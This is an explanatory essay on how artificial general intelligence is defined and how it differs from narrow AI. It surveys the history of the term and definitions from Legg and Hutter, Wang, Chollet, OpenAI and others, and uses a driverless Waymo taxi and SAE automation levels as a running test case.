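# What distinguishes artificial general intelligence from narrow AI, and which tasks would require it

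## What do people mean by narrow and general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can competently do a very wide range of tasks, including ones its builders never had in mind. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which does one task or a limited family of tasks and has to be rebuilt or retrained before it can do others. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform, and a few doubt that the distinction describes a real difference.

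A chess engine, a self-driving car and a language model differ in the range of tasks they can do. The chess engine receives a position and returns a move. IBM's Deep Blue did this well enough to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could do nothing else, not even play draughts or explain in words why a move was good. The self-driving car uses readings from cameras and other sensors to steer, brake and accelerate. Traffic is messier than chess because other drivers are partly hidden and don't always act sensibly, but the car can still only drive. It cannot fly a plane or plan a delivery firm's week, and even on the road it works only in the conditions its engineers designed for, called its operational design domain. A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. The same model can draft a contract, translate a recipe and explain one of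 Deep Blue's moves. It is harder to say what falls outside its job, because that job isn't much narrower than replying to whatever people type.

*Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel's opening chapter in the book that popularised the term AGI, lists chess-playing, driving, medical diagnosis, algebra and theorem-proving as narrow specialities. It appeared in the 2000s, before there was anything like today's language models, which have made the terms "narrow" and "general" harder to apply.

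### Skill, generality and autonomy

A *task* is a piece of work with some way of telling whether it went well. The *environment* is whatever the system senses and acts on, such as a chessboard, a city street or a conversation. The *objective* is the measure of success. It can be simple, such as checkmate, or combine several requirements, as for a self-driving car that has to reach its destination, injure nobody, obey the traffic code and not make its passengers sick. *Training* adjusts a program's internal numbers, through examples or practice, until its outputs do well by the objective. Not every system depends on training; Deep Blue's programmers wrote much of its chess knowledge by hand.

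*Generalisation* means handling situations that differ from those met before. Narrow systems do this all the time. Most chess games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, and an engine that could handle only recorded positions would be useless. A self-driving car meets a new arrangement of vans, cyclists and puddles every minute. But narrow systems cannot generalise from chess to draughts, or from driving to flying. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, accordingly writes of contexts "qualitatively very different" from those a system has seen. The distinction is therefore one of degree, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much contexts differ.

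Goertzel also describes something closer to a practical test. If a narrow system's context or the specification of its task changes even a little, it generally needs "some level of human reprogramming or reconfiguration" to work as well as it did, whereas people mostly adapt on their own. This description is useful because it focuses on who does the adapting. If the rules of chess changed to let pawns move backwards, a human player could carry on, though rather badly at first. A conventional chess engine would need a programmer to rewrite the code that lists the legal moves, and whatever it had stored about good pawn structure would become bad advice. Similarly, if a self-driving car were moved from a country that drives on the right to one that drives on the left, its maker would have to retrain and test it, while a human driver would be nervous at first but could adjust within an afternoon.

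The test is rough because "a little" is undefined and people need retraining too. An airline pilot who changes to another type of aircraft, for example, has to retrain. Nobody concludes from this that pilots are narrow systems, presumably because pilots do the learning themselves and their instructors don't have to reprogram them.

Discussions of narrow and general AI tend to mix up skill, generality and autonomy. Skill is how well a system does a given task. Generality is the breadth of tasks it can do or learn. Autonomy is how far it acts without human direction. The chess program Deep Blue had extraordinary skill and almost no generality. A thermostat can run for years unattended, so autonomy requires neither breadth nor much skill. A driverless car has a great deal of autonomy, which is probably why it strikes people as more "general" than a chess program, but it is still narrow. A language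 model that answers one question and waits for the next has breadth but very little autonomy, unless someone connects it to other software and lets it act.

Specialists have not always kept these apart either. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel mentions a formal definition he once gave of generality of intelligence, as distinct from degree of intelligence. Yet the chapter he wrote with Pennachin describes AGI as a program that solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and that also "controls itself autonomously", with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. This description combines breadth, autonomy and something like an inner life, though a system could seemingly have the breadth without the other two.

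A language model looks general by the reconfiguration test, since a user can switch it from contracts to recipes by typing a line. Goertzel nevertheless classed the models of mid-2023 as narrow, though to do so he replaced the word "narrow" with "closed-scope". He says their scope is a subset of the tasks for which people have put examples on the Internet. This scope is broader than that of any individual human mind, but limited to what humanity knew how to do when engineers collected the training text. He argues that human intelligence is open-ended because many of the tasks now on the Internet are things nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago.

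There is something in this, but it compares one model at one date with an entire species over a century. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that schoolchildren who pass calculus do something that was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. This doesn't mean the children are more intelligent, since the species has accumulated knowledge in the meantime. A single person from 1923, shut in with the libraries of 1923, would not have come up with the Internet either. So the open-endedness Goertzel has in mind may belong more to societies than to individual minds, in which case it is a strange thing to demand of a single system.

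### Where the terms came from

The goal of general AI is older than the term. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) set out to find how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They asked for ten men and two months, and expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems.

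The General Problem Solver was an early program that aimed at generality. It split a goal into subgoals, and split those again until simple rules of thumb could solve them. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit and the sum must be correct. Pennachin and Goertzel deny that these were really general problems, because the program learned nothing from solving them, and they blame its rigidity for the limited kinds of problem it could handle. They concede that any planning mind probably has to split goals into subgoals.

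Mainstream AI moved towards domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because general intelligence had proved very hard to build (Wang, 2007, in *Artificial General Intelligence*). Much of this work assumed that solved subproblems would add up to the whole. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this was much less true than most people believed, arguing that the best way to build one aspect of a mind on its own is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School defended narrow work, telling Scientific American that goals such as game-playing later helped to advance machine intelligence. She also said that "AGI" had served as a pejorative, separating researchers doing meaningful work from those supposedly wasting their time. Bryson's view of narrow work seems the stronger one, since the transformer,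 the neural network design inside today's language models, first became known for translating between languages, a very domain-specific problem.

The term "strong AI" causes confusion because it has two meanings. The philosopher John Searle used it for a claim he wanted to attack, that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things, in the wording quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. This sense concerns understanding rather than breadth, so a program that truly understood only chess would be strong AI, while a machine that could do every job without understanding any of them would not. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, later used "strong AI" for broadly capable machines and "narrow AI" as its opposite.

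The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, feared that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an unstable arms race. He reasoned that people set the limit on industrial production and war because they tire, make mistakes, go home to rest, and resist being herded into senseless fighting. Computers had multiplied what engineers and commanders could do, but there had never been a general replacement for the human brain. With such a replacement, a state could order a fully automated war machine into action without delay or resistance. The AI would have to be general because the war machine would still depend on people if even one post required a human.

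By Gubrud's definition, AGI systems are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They can learn facts about the world in general and draw conclusions from them, and they could take over the thinking that people do in almost any part of industry or war. They need not copy the brain. They also need not be conscious, which distinguishes Gubrud's idea from Searle's. Gubrud's examples of jobs for such systems are organising and running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

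People explained AGI through example tasks from the start, and they had described the ambition the same way before it had this name. The Dartmouth proposal is a short list of abilities. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of its signatories, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Such lists are vivid, but they can mislead readers into thinking that each task requires AGI. Gubrud claimed that one kind of system could do all the jobs he named, but it doesn't follow that any one of them needs such a system. Autopilots were already flying airliners when he wrote, and he noted that computers had replaced brains in many lines of work.

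Gubrud's phrase did not spread, and the field later got it from another source. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel says he was not especially fond of the term, but he liked "strong AI" less, because of its association with Searle and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needlessly insulting name for a chess program like Deep Blue. He learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. The book came out in 2005 by Goertzel's account and in 2006 by Wang's, and about forty researchers attended a first workshop in 2006.

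One of the book's contributors, Voss (2002), defined general intelligence without a list of jobs. *Essentials of general intelligence* describes it as the domain-independent skills needed to acquire domain-specific knowledge, or "the ability to learn anything". Under this definition, a system that cannot yet run a factory might count as general if it could learn to, even though a system that already runs one superbly might not.

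### A demanding definition to test

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems call for different abilities, and these can conflict. Much of what makes young children fast, flexible learners also makes them poor long-term planners. The founders of the AGI field agree with much of Gopnik's argument. Pennachin and Goertzel write that human intelligence is not all that general, and Goertzel writes that no real-world intelligence ever will be. Researchers still disagree about whether broad and narrow systems differ in degree or in kind. Goertzel uses the term "core AGI hypothesis" for the view that they differ in kind, so that building a sufficiently broad system is qualitatively different from building a narrow one. He says the wider AI field is far from a consensus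 on it.

One way to make the difference between narrow AI and AGI a difference in kind is to define AGI more strictly, as a system that handles arbitrary tasks while its rules of thumb keep changing and the values it serves conflict. This is not a standard definition, and none of the researchers discussed so far proposed it, but it seems to capture what a self-driving car lacks even when it drives very well.

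"Arbitrary tasks" can be read in the way Wang and Goertzel put it in 2007: the system has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". The phrase cannot sensibly mean that the system solves every problem. Wang calls that reading naive and says that no AGI research has ever had it as a goal. A more popular reading is every problem that humans can solve, which critics find too centred on humans. The 2007 wording is more useful for a test because, like Voss's definition, it allows the system to learn a task such as running a mine and does not require it to know how from the start.

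A task meets the condition of changing methods when the rules of thumb that solve it stop working and the system has to replace them partway through. This is close to Goertzel's reconfiguration test, but the context changes during the task. Unlike the rules of chess, roads and traffic do change, but often slowly enough for a car's engineers to keep up.

Values conflict when the people affected want incompatible things and have no agreed way to rank the outcomes. Definitions of AGI seldom mention such conflicts; the closest item in the older lists is probably Minsky's mention of office politics. Chess involves no conflict of this kind, and driving involves a little, since a passenger in a hurry and a pedestrian at a crossing want different things from the car. But lawmakers and the manufacturer settle most of that before the car leaves the factory.

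The formula combines a property of systems, the ability to handle arbitrary tasks, with two properties of tasks, changing methods and conflicting values. A single task can have both of those properties, so a system built for it may not need to handle arbitrary tasks. This matters for planning a national economy, running a country's infrastructure controls, and coordinating drones under radio jamming, the three jobs that people might say require AGI by this standard. A drone swarm that keeps losing its radio links may need to keep changing its methods, but it is not obvious that it also needs to be able to draft a contract.

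## How is AGI defined, and where does each definition put a self-driving car?

The strict definition of AGI, which involves changing methods and conflicting values, is one of many. The definitions differ mainly in which tasks count and whether a system must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses these two questions as the axes of a map. The task axis has four scopes: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do.

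A driverless taxi like Waymo's is a good test case for the definitions because it is very capable but does only one thing. It carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for driving automation. A Level 4 car, such as this taxi, does all the driving under specific conditions, and a Level 5 car would do so under all conditions.

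The taxi belongs near the "do" end of the map, and driving is a small part of even the smallest scope. It would not qualify as AGI under any of the definitions below, but how close it comes and what its makers would have to change depend on the definition.

### Adding up performance over every environment

The most ambitious definition is a formula by Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter. They surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and summarized the common features in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This defines intelligence rather than AGI, but according to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), they also proposed it as a basis for any test of AGI.

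To make this mathematical, Legg and Hutter describe an agent that sends actions to an environment and gets perceptions back. The agent also receives rewards, which are numbers, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. They chose rewards because building in a goal would limit each agent to one, and explaining a goal in words doesn't work well even with a dog. The taxi has the kind of built-in goal they wanted to avoid, since its engineers fixed that goal before it carried any passengers.

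The agent's intelligence is then:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

π (pi) is the agent and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its score. μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward has an upper limit. V is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The score is the sum (Σ) over all environments in E of V times 2 to the power of minus K(μ), so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

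Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that environments must be weighted because there are infinitely many of them, with no limit on their complexity, so a plain average is impossible. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains that they gave more weight to simple environments to encourage agents to apply Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

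For example, suppose there are only three environments, with K = 3, 4 and 5, and an agent can earn a reward of at most 1 in each. Two specialists each score 1 in one environment and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.4 in all three.

| Agent | K = 3 (weight 0.125) | K = 4 (weight 0.0625) | K = 5 (weight 0.03125) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist at K = 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
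| Generalist | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0875 |
| Specialist at K = 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The generalist beats the K = 4 specialist despite being mediocre at everything. But it loses to the K = 3 specialist, which is just as narrow, and would have to score about 0.57 everywhere to tie. So breadth raises an agent's score, but the formula doesn't measure breadth alone, because success in simpler environments counts for more. The example exaggerates the effect of simplicity. There are many more long programs than short ones, so the real sum would include a great many complex environments, though each would still count for very little.

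Even superb driving would add practically nothing to the taxi's score, because a program that simulates city traffic has to be long. If it took only 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 typed characters, its weight would be less than 1 divided by 10 to the power of 300. Most of the taxi's score would come from whatever its steering commands happened to earn in very simple environments that have nothing to do with roads, so the taxi could easily rank below a program that plays noughts and crosses.

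The result also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the programs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion to choose the machine by a rule, such as taking the one with the fewest internal states. Without a rule, one could pick a machine on which "city traffic" is a built-in instruction three bits long. The taxi would then be the specialist at K = 3 and would score as highly intelligent.

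Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the formula as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could be strong across all computable environments, and that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability. The first objection is fair if the goal is a high score everywhere, but the formula only ranks agents, without setting a score at which one becomes general. The second seems weaker. V adds up reward over the whole time an agent spends in an environment, so an agent that learns quickly collects more than one that learns slowly. Legg and Hutter see intelligence as learning as fast as the problem allows. They say that solving a hard problem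 immediately is a matter of experience, and that solving it eventually might only take trying a vast number of solutions.

### Learning rather than doing

Pei Wang, one of the founders of the AGI field, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". This definition centers on learning and does not include a score. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains "insufficient knowledge and resources" as three conditions. The system is finite, with limited memory and processing time; it works in real time; and it is open, which means that its builders did not specify the content of its tasks before they developed it.

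The taxi meets two of these conditions. Its computers are finite, and it must respond in real time when a child runs into the road. But it isn't open, because its engineers knew from the start that it would drive. It probably falls short on adaptation too. By Goertzel's test of who does the reconfiguring, the company adapts, rather than the taxi, when engineers retrain the software after a week of incidents. Schank, whose definition appears with Wang's in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), also describes intelligence as adaptation: "Intelligence means getting better over time."

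*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that Wang treats adaptation as more a matter of effort than of outcome. An intelligent system makes the fullest use of what it has, but may still fail. A taxi that taught itself to drive badly could therefore be more intelligent than one that drove perfectly and never changed. This view of intelligence is defensible, but it makes the definition a poor guide to whether a system can do a particular job, such as keeping a power grid running, where the outcome matters.

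Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counts success at tasks but also considers how much built-in knowledge and training data a system needed to achieve it. He objects to ordinary AI testing because engineers can supply enough of either to push a system to almost any level at a given task without making it better at handling anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how well a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills over some range of tasks, allowing for how much generalisation those tasks require.

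Chollet's definition of intelligence rightly focuses on how much help a driver needed to reach a given level of skill. Suppose a teenager learns to drive in fifty hours of lessons, and a car reaches the same standard after ten million miles of recorded traffic. By this definition, the teenager looks far more intelligent. The gap is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because the teenager has already spent seventeen years learning how objects and people move. A fair comparison would count that experience, along with whatever the engineers built into the car.

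Chollet also explains why skilled machines seem more general than they are. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. This inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers did the learning, and it fails for the taxi in the same way. A human driver could probably have become a decent cook, but the taxi's good driving is no evidence that it could learn to cook.

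Chollet describes four degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game has none, because nothing in the game can be new to it. Local generalisation, or robustness, is handling new examples of a familiar kind. An image classifier trained on labelled pictures of cats and dogs does this when it sorts pictures it hasn't seen. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is handling a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including in situations the makers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet's only examples of it are humans and possibly other intelligent species. He reserves "generality" for extreme generalisation over the tasks within human experience. He adds "universality", which covers any task that anything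 could practically tackle in our universe, but doesn't think it a reasonable goal for AI.

He writes that a Level 5 car "could be said to display broad generalization", and he says the same of a household robot that could pass Wozniak's coffee test. On this scale, a car that can drive anywhere would rank well above the cat-and-dog classifier but well below a person. The scale allows for systems between "narrow" and "general", and the self-driving car, the standard example of narrow AI, would be one of them if it worked everywhere.

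The Level 4 taxi is harder to place, but it probably belongs somewhere between local and broad generalisation. It meets things on the road that nobody predicted, though its makers chose its operating area partly to keep such surprises rare. Broad generalisation is also supposed to need no further human help, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a Waymo car may request human assistance in unusual cases. Chollet thought in 2019 that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached the broad level.

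Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers. Suppose the taxi steers safely round a mattress on a motorway, having never encountered one before. If an engineer once wrote a rule for large soft objects, much of the credit belongs to the engineer. Chollet's "developer-aware" generalisation includes only situations that neither the system nor its developers had encountered. This is the better standard for judging a claim of generality, but it is hard for outsiders to apply because they rarely know what the engineers had thought of.

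### Doing the work that people do

OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses an economic standard, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On Goldfeder and colleagues' map, this definition is about what a system does, and it covers only human work that is worth paying for. The taxi is highly autonomous and people pay for driving, so it fails the definition only because it doesn't do most of the work people pay for.

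The taxi's makers could not fix this by making it a better driver, but they might not need to make it more general either. The Charter uses the plural "systems", and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes economic definitions as covering a system "or collection of systems". If a collection counts, a taxi, a contract-drafter, a warehouse robot and several thousand other specialized systems might together qualify as AGI, even though none of them would be general enough to do another's job.

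OpenAI has reportedly used a definition even further from generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites December 2024 reporting on an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A self-driving taxi business that made enough profit could pass a test like that even if its cars could only drive.

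An economic definition has the advantage of measuring what happens to work, which people care about. Aguilera Briones credits it for this but objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's abilities, and it can match human abilities that nobody pays for. Goldfeder and colleagues add the practical difficulty that the list of tasks to check keeps growing.

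Meredith Ringel Morris and seven co-authors, including Sohl-Dickstein and Legg, proposed a grid instead of a single threshold in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024). Its rows rank performance. "Emerging" is about the level of an unskilled person, "competent" is the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" is better than everyone. Its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid, with Deep Blue as a virtuoso narrow system and the chess engine Stockfish as a superhuman one. Morris and colleagues put the language models of the time in the lowest AI row of the general column, as "emerging AGI".

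The taxi goes in the narrow column, and its row depends on how its safety record and driving manners compare with those of skilled drivers. The general column is for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Driving is a physical task, so even a car that could drive perfectly anywhere on Earth would stay in the narrow column, no closer to AGI on this grid than the chess engine Stockfish.

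Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two columns because they see generality as a matter of degree, and a range of tasks can indeed be slightly wider or narrower. They propose six levels. A G.0 system can do nothing, and a G.1 system has a single speciality that doesn't transfer even to closely related domains. A G.2 system has mastered a group of related tasks, a G.3 system succeeds across different kinds of domain, a G.4 system covers most human cognitive domains, and a G.5 system can do every human cognitive task. They rate autonomy and the complexity of a system's goals on separate scales, also from 0 to 5.

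| System | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These ratings are two researchers' judgements, not test results, and someone else might well rate a system a level higher or lower. In the table, the taxi has the highest autonomy but less generality than a chatbot from 2022. It matches the language model with tools on goal complexity because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort in changing traffic. A system can apparently handle quite difficult trade-offs and still be narrow, which matters for any definition of AGI that includes conflicting values.

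Two later proposals again base their tasks on human cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind followed the grid with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities an AGI should match. The self-driving taxi would do badly on both, since most of what a well-educated adult can do doesn't involve driving.

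### Are people general?

Several of these definitions treat humans as the model of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that humans are generally intelligent. They think people define generality by what humans can do and then cite humans as proof of it. In their view, humans are specialised but seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots.

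Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever. They argue that he isn't good at chess, because computers play far better and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. He is good only by the standards of humans, who are bad at chess. Humans are very good at walking, seeing and handling objects because their ancestors' survival depended on it. These tasks are hard for machines. Other animals do things that humans cannot do well, such as navigating by echo.

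Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, would act well in every computable environment. They argue that the brain is general in a different sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither universal nor general. They don't think it's obvious that the brain resembles an all-purpose computer. Even if it does, they argue, a real brain has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

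A self-driving taxi's onboard computer could also run any program, given enough memory and time, so being all-purpose in that sense doesn't distinguish a person from a taxi. Goertzel's test does, since the person can take up chess, law or plumbing without reprogramming. Hassabis and Musk are right to make learning part of the claim, though the condition "given enough time, memory and data" weakens that claim considerably. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that both may cover only a sliver of all possible problems, but the person's sliver is far wider. If no finite thing can be general, the word can't be used to describe that difference.

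Their replacement for AGI is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and would also fill gaps where humans are incapable. On the map it sits near the "learn" end, with a scope of anything important. They prefer it partly because speed of learning can be measured, and partly because they expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. The taxi fails this definition too, because it can't learn a new trade. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence still keeps most of the breadth that people usually associate with AGI.

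### One claim of arrival, several verdicts

The choice of definition matters when someone announces that AGI is already here. In a June 2026 preprint, Aguilera Briones used the main families of definition to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones constructed this claim from arguments that were common between 2023 and 2025, so it isn't any one person's exact position.

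The claim can hold if AGI means beating humans at cognitive tasks and one accepts the claimant's choice of tasks. It is undecided under the economic definition because nobody has supplied evidence that the systems can replace workers across most of the economy. The systems rank as "emerging" on Morris and colleagues' grid, below competent AGI. The claim fails on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because the systems' abilities were uneven, with strong knowledge and very weak long-term memory. It also fails on Chollet's definition, based on a low score on his ARC puzzles in a 2025 competition. Other researchers think "AGI" cannot have a single agreed definition and decline to answer yes or no.

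Aguilera Briones finds that much of the claim's persuasive force comes from a mismatch between how demanding "a well-educated adult" sounds and how little the claim requires. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the standard is demanding because a system has to match that adult across the whole range of cognitive abilities. The claim only requires a system to outperform the adult on "many" tasks, which the claimant gets to choose. Merging, reversing, parking on a hill and driving at night are all separate tasks, and one could easily list fifty of them. A self-driving taxi that beat most adults at all fifty would have outperformed them on many tasks, even if it could do nothing but drive.

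One person chose the definitions, sorted them into families and did the scoring, and Aguilera Briones says that other people would need to repeat the exercise before it counted as validated. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmark, has recorded far higher scores from the systems of 2026, so some of the verdicts might be different today. The main result depends much less on the date, because it compares definitions applied to the same systems, and people who agree on everything a system does can still disagree about whether it is AGI.

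Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude from this confusion that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. They argue that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus and that its vagueness encourages bad science, since claims about something undefined are hard to refute. The vagueness also lets people present choices about values as purely technical ones. A goal may catch on through luck or commercial incentives rather than merit, and the pursuit of AGI tends to exclude many of the disciplines and communities that AGI would affect.

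Their criticism of "generality" is the most relevant here. They list eight things that researchers have meant by it, including the variety of tasks a system can do, its performance on data it hasn't seen, the variety of its inputs and outputs, and its ability to accept problems stated in a general language. The taxi is general in some of these senses, because it copes with traffic it has never met and combines several kinds of sensor data. It isn't general in others, because it has only one job and can't take on a problem in algebra. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call postponing such distinctions "generality debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that become harder to fix the longer engineers leave them. They recommend specific goals, many goals instead of one, and a wider range of people choosing them.

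They consider the reply that the field needs better definitions of AGI, not fewer people pursuing it. They accept that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps by separating disagreements that other accounts conflate, and they can't rule out further improvements. But they think AGI appeals to people precisely because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the word is now so hyped that careful definitions won't rescue it.

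This argument is stronger against AGI as a goal than against AGI as a description, because people will go on claiming that systems are general and the rest of us need some way to check. As a goal, AGI also has a practical drawback that the taxi doesn't share. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Gebru and Torres's point that engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which is hard to do when its makers advertise it for any environment. The taxi's operational design domain lists such conditions, so its makers can test whether it works where they say it should. The makers of a system meant for arbitrary tasks would first have to decide which tasks to test.

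## Would a car that can drive anywhere need general intelligence?

A driverless taxi's makers decide where it drives, which keeps it away from many situations it would handle badly. Some people argue that a car would have to be an AGI to drive anywhere a human driver could. If they are right, driving counts as narrow AI only when it is restricted in this way.

### One decision, from the sensors to the brakes

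In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had detected someone and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the collision (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, 2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, said the child had minor injuries.

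A car in this situation has a fraction of a second to turn raw measurements into braking. The first stage is *sensing*, in which cameras record colour and shape, radar measures speed, and lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. None of these sensors can detect the child behind the SUV until some part of the child sticks out. *Recognition* uses neural networks trained on many examples to sort the measurements into objects such as vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and follows each object from moment to moment. *Prediction* estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each, since a pedestrian at the kerb may wait or walk.

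*Planning* compares the car's possible next actions and picks the one with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose that hitting a person carries a penalty of 10,000 and each second of delay a penalty of 1. The car is about to pass the SUV, and nobody is in sight. At its current speed, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone who steps out, so the expected penalty is 10. Slowing down cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000 but takes three seconds longer, so the expected penalty is 1 + 3 = 4, and the car slows down. These numbers are invented, and a real planner also accounts for traffic law, comfort and many other factors. But an engineer has to choose figures like the 10,000 in advance, and in doing so decides how much to delay passengers for the safety of other people.

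*Control* turns the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking. A car braking hard slows from 17 mph to 6 mph in about 0.6 seconds, over about three metres. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so at 6 mph the car has about an eighth of the energy it had at 17 mph. The software repeats the whole cycle many times a second. It needs very little information about children to do this, mainly that they are small and quick and sometimes come out from behind parked cars.

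### What Level 5 adds to Level 4

The scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, the engineering society. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes Levels 2 to 5. The lower levels cover cars that give only warnings or momentary help, and cars that steer or control their speed but not both.

| SAE level | What the system does | What a person has to do |
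|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and be ready to take over at any time |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Sit in the driver's seat and take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

A Level 3 system can hand a problem to the person in the driver's seat, but a Level 4 system has to deal with it, if only by pulling over. A Level 5 system has to do the same without the limits of an operational design domain, which can restrict a Level 4 system to particular streets, types of road, weather or times of day. Level 4 can therefore cover systems as different as a shuttle that circles one car park and a taxi that drives everywhere except in snow.

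By "all conditions", SAE means those in which a typical human driver could reasonably drive, so a Level 5 car need not set off into a flood or a white-out. IIHS says no Level 5 car exists yet.

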